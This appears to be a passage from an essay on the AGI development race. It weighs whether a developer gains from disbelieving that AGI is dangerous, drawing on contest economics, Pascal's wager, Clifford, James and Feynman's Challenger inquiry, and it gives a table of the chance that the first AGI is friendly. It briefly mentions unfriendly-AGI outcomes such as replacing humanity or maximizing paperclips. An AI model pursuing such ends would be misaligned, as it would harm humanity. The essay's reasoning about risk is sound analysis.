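A developer who underestimates the danger makes a different mistake, because it underestimates the downside of moving fast. *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) found that a moderate error of this kind can help. In its model, as Santos-Pinto and Sekeris describe it, an overconfident player underestimates the burden of effort and so works harder, which discourages an unbiased opponent. This supports the commenter if worried rivals give up when they see an unworried developer speeding ahead. In the two-team AI race, worried rivals instead cut their precautions, so a team known to underestimate the risk does worse there.

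Santos-Pinto and Sekeris studied players who overestimate what their own effort achieves. In the simplest version of their model, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, as in the constant-chance race. When all the players make this error, its effect depends on how many there are. If the prize is worth 100 and there are four players with accurate beliefs, each spends 18.75. If each thinks its own effort counts double, it spends 24, so together they spend 96, nearly the full value of the prize. With only two players, the same error makes both spend less because each thinks it is comfortably ahead.

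Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also found that more overconfidence always brings more entrants into the contest and can keep rational players out. An unworried developer may therefore gain from its confidence if no other developer shares it, but several overconfident developers may use up most of what they hoped to win.

### Evidence and usefulness

Philosophers distinguish evidential reasons for a belief, which concern whether it is true, from practical reasons, which concern whether holding it does any good. If safety methods kept failing as AI systems became more capable, that would be an evidential reason to believe AGI is dangerous. If the belief slowed a developer down, that would be a practical reason not to hold it, but it would have no bearing on what an AGI would do.

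The best-known practical argument for a belief is the wager in Blaise Pascal's *Pensées* (1670). Pascal thought that reason couldn't settle whether God exists, but that a believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses little if not. Believing is then the better bet even if God's existence is very unlikely. A common objection is that some other god might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward, so believing could also bring an infinite loss.

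The commenter thought the Scary Idea had the same flaw as the wager, because it was based on one huge, improbable outcome and left out the others. Believing that AGI is dangerous can raise or lower the risk of an unfriendly one, so assuming a worse catastrophe makes both effects matter more without showing which is larger. This is a good objection to arguing for the belief from the size of the catastrophe alone.

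But the commenter's advice is also a kind of wager, since it recommends giving up a belief because of its effects. The commenter separately objected that a 1 percent estimate of the danger was far too high. That objection would justify disbelief if it were right, whatever the effect on anyone's speed.

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason to believe something. Suppose somebody offers you a million dollars to believe that the number of stars is even. An evidentialist would say you have a reason to want this belief, and perhaps to try to acquire it, but no reason to think the number is even. W. K. Clifford took a strict view of this kind in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), arguing that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

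Pragmatists reply that the money is a reason to believe, even if it is hard to act on. William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), defended going beyond the evidence when a choice is momentous and unavoidable and the evidence can't settle it. His most persuasive cases are beliefs that help make themselves true. For example, a climber who has to leap across a gap is more likely to succeed if he believes he can.

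Unlike the climber's confidence, the belief that AGI is dangerous is about what would happen if someone built an AGI without special care. Optimism doesn't make such an AGI any safer, and taking care doesn't make the belief false.

Even if practical reasons count, people can't usually adopt a belief just because it would be useful. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* that someone who knew they had acquired a belief at will, regardless of its truth, couldn't seriously think of it as a belief about how things are. Pascal advised people who couldn't make themselves believe in God to act like believers, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came.

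A developer who wanted to stop worrying could do something similar by avoiding news of accidents, hiring cheerful colleagues and keeping the safety team out of meetings. This might work, but it would also hide information the developer needs for other decisions, such as when to stop a training run or whether to support a common rule for all developers.

### Wanting not to believe

Few developers will deliberately try to change their beliefs. Wanting to win is more likely to affect how they judge the evidence. Clifford described a shipowner who knew his ship was old and might need expensive repairs. He talked himself out of his doubts, sincerely came to believe the ship was safe, and sent it to sea full of emigrants. When it sank, he collected the insurance money. Clifford thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on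 the evidence he had.

George Akerlof and William Dickens applied the same idea to workers in dangerous industries. According to FEE, a foundation that promotes free-market economics, they argued that workers take hazardous jobs for the higher pay, then persuade themselves that the jobs are safe and don't buy safety equipment. People who join an AI company for money or prestige might likewise come to think its work is safe.

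The physicist Richard Feynman found a large difference of this kind when he helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers were much closer. Feynman suggested that managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to maintain funding.

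The commenter's argument is convenient for anyone who wants to win, because it lets them treat their doubts about safety as a handicap. Shulman had warned in 2008 that people would apply the reasoning about reckless rivals in a biased way. Worried people can be biased too. A founder who wants to run an AI company may exaggerate the danger from other developers because that makes starting the company look like a duty. Developers should therefore get estimates of the danger from people who neither profit from a release nor have built a career on warning about the danger.

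### The case for the commenter and the reply to it

The commenter's argument is stronger if it is about whether to spread the belief. Trying to persuade somebody is an action, so practical reasons apply to it even if evidentialists are right. The commenter also doubted that discussing the Scary Idea reduces the risk unless people also discuss its effect on the race.

Warnings about AGI may mainly persuade people who were already careful. Suppose one careful project has a q of 50 percent and its three equally fast rivals each have a q of 20 percent. Any project that accepts the warning loses 20 percent of its speed and raises its q by five percentage points.

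| Who accepts the warning | Chance that the first AGI is friendly |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 27.5% |
| Only the careful project | 27.4% |
| Only one of the rivals | 28.9% |
| All four projects | 32.5% |

Persuading only the careful project that AGI is dangerous does very slight harm, while persuading one of its rivals does some good. Anyone spreading this belief should therefore try hardest to persuade the least careful developers. This supports the commenter's complaint about warnings that reach only the conscientious. But it is a reason to persuade more people, and it gives the careful project no reason to think that AGI is safe.

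The commenter's argument is much weaker as advice to a developer about its own beliefs. If the danger is real, a project that ignores it is more likely to come first but less likely to build a friendly AGI. If care raises q from 20 to 50 percent, as in the earlier example, a developer that ignores the danger comes first in 25 of 100 races but builds a friendly AGI in only 5 of them. A careful developer comes first in about 21 races and builds a friendly AGI in 10 or 11 of them.

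Even someone who only wants a worthy successor to humanity has to take some care to get one, and so has a reason to know what happens to developers who don't. The commenter might object that they didn't need the AGI to be friendly, since they were willing to see it replace humanity if it surpassed us. But the other participant pointed out that an AGI might instead turn the galaxy into a computer for calculating digits of pi, and the commenter said they would try to make sure that theirs didn't just make paperclips.

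If the danger isn't real, ignoring it does no harm and the faster developer does better. A developer therefore can't judge whether the belief is useful without first estimating how likely it is to be true. Making that estimate means forming a view of the danger from the evidence, after which the developer only has to choose how much care to take.
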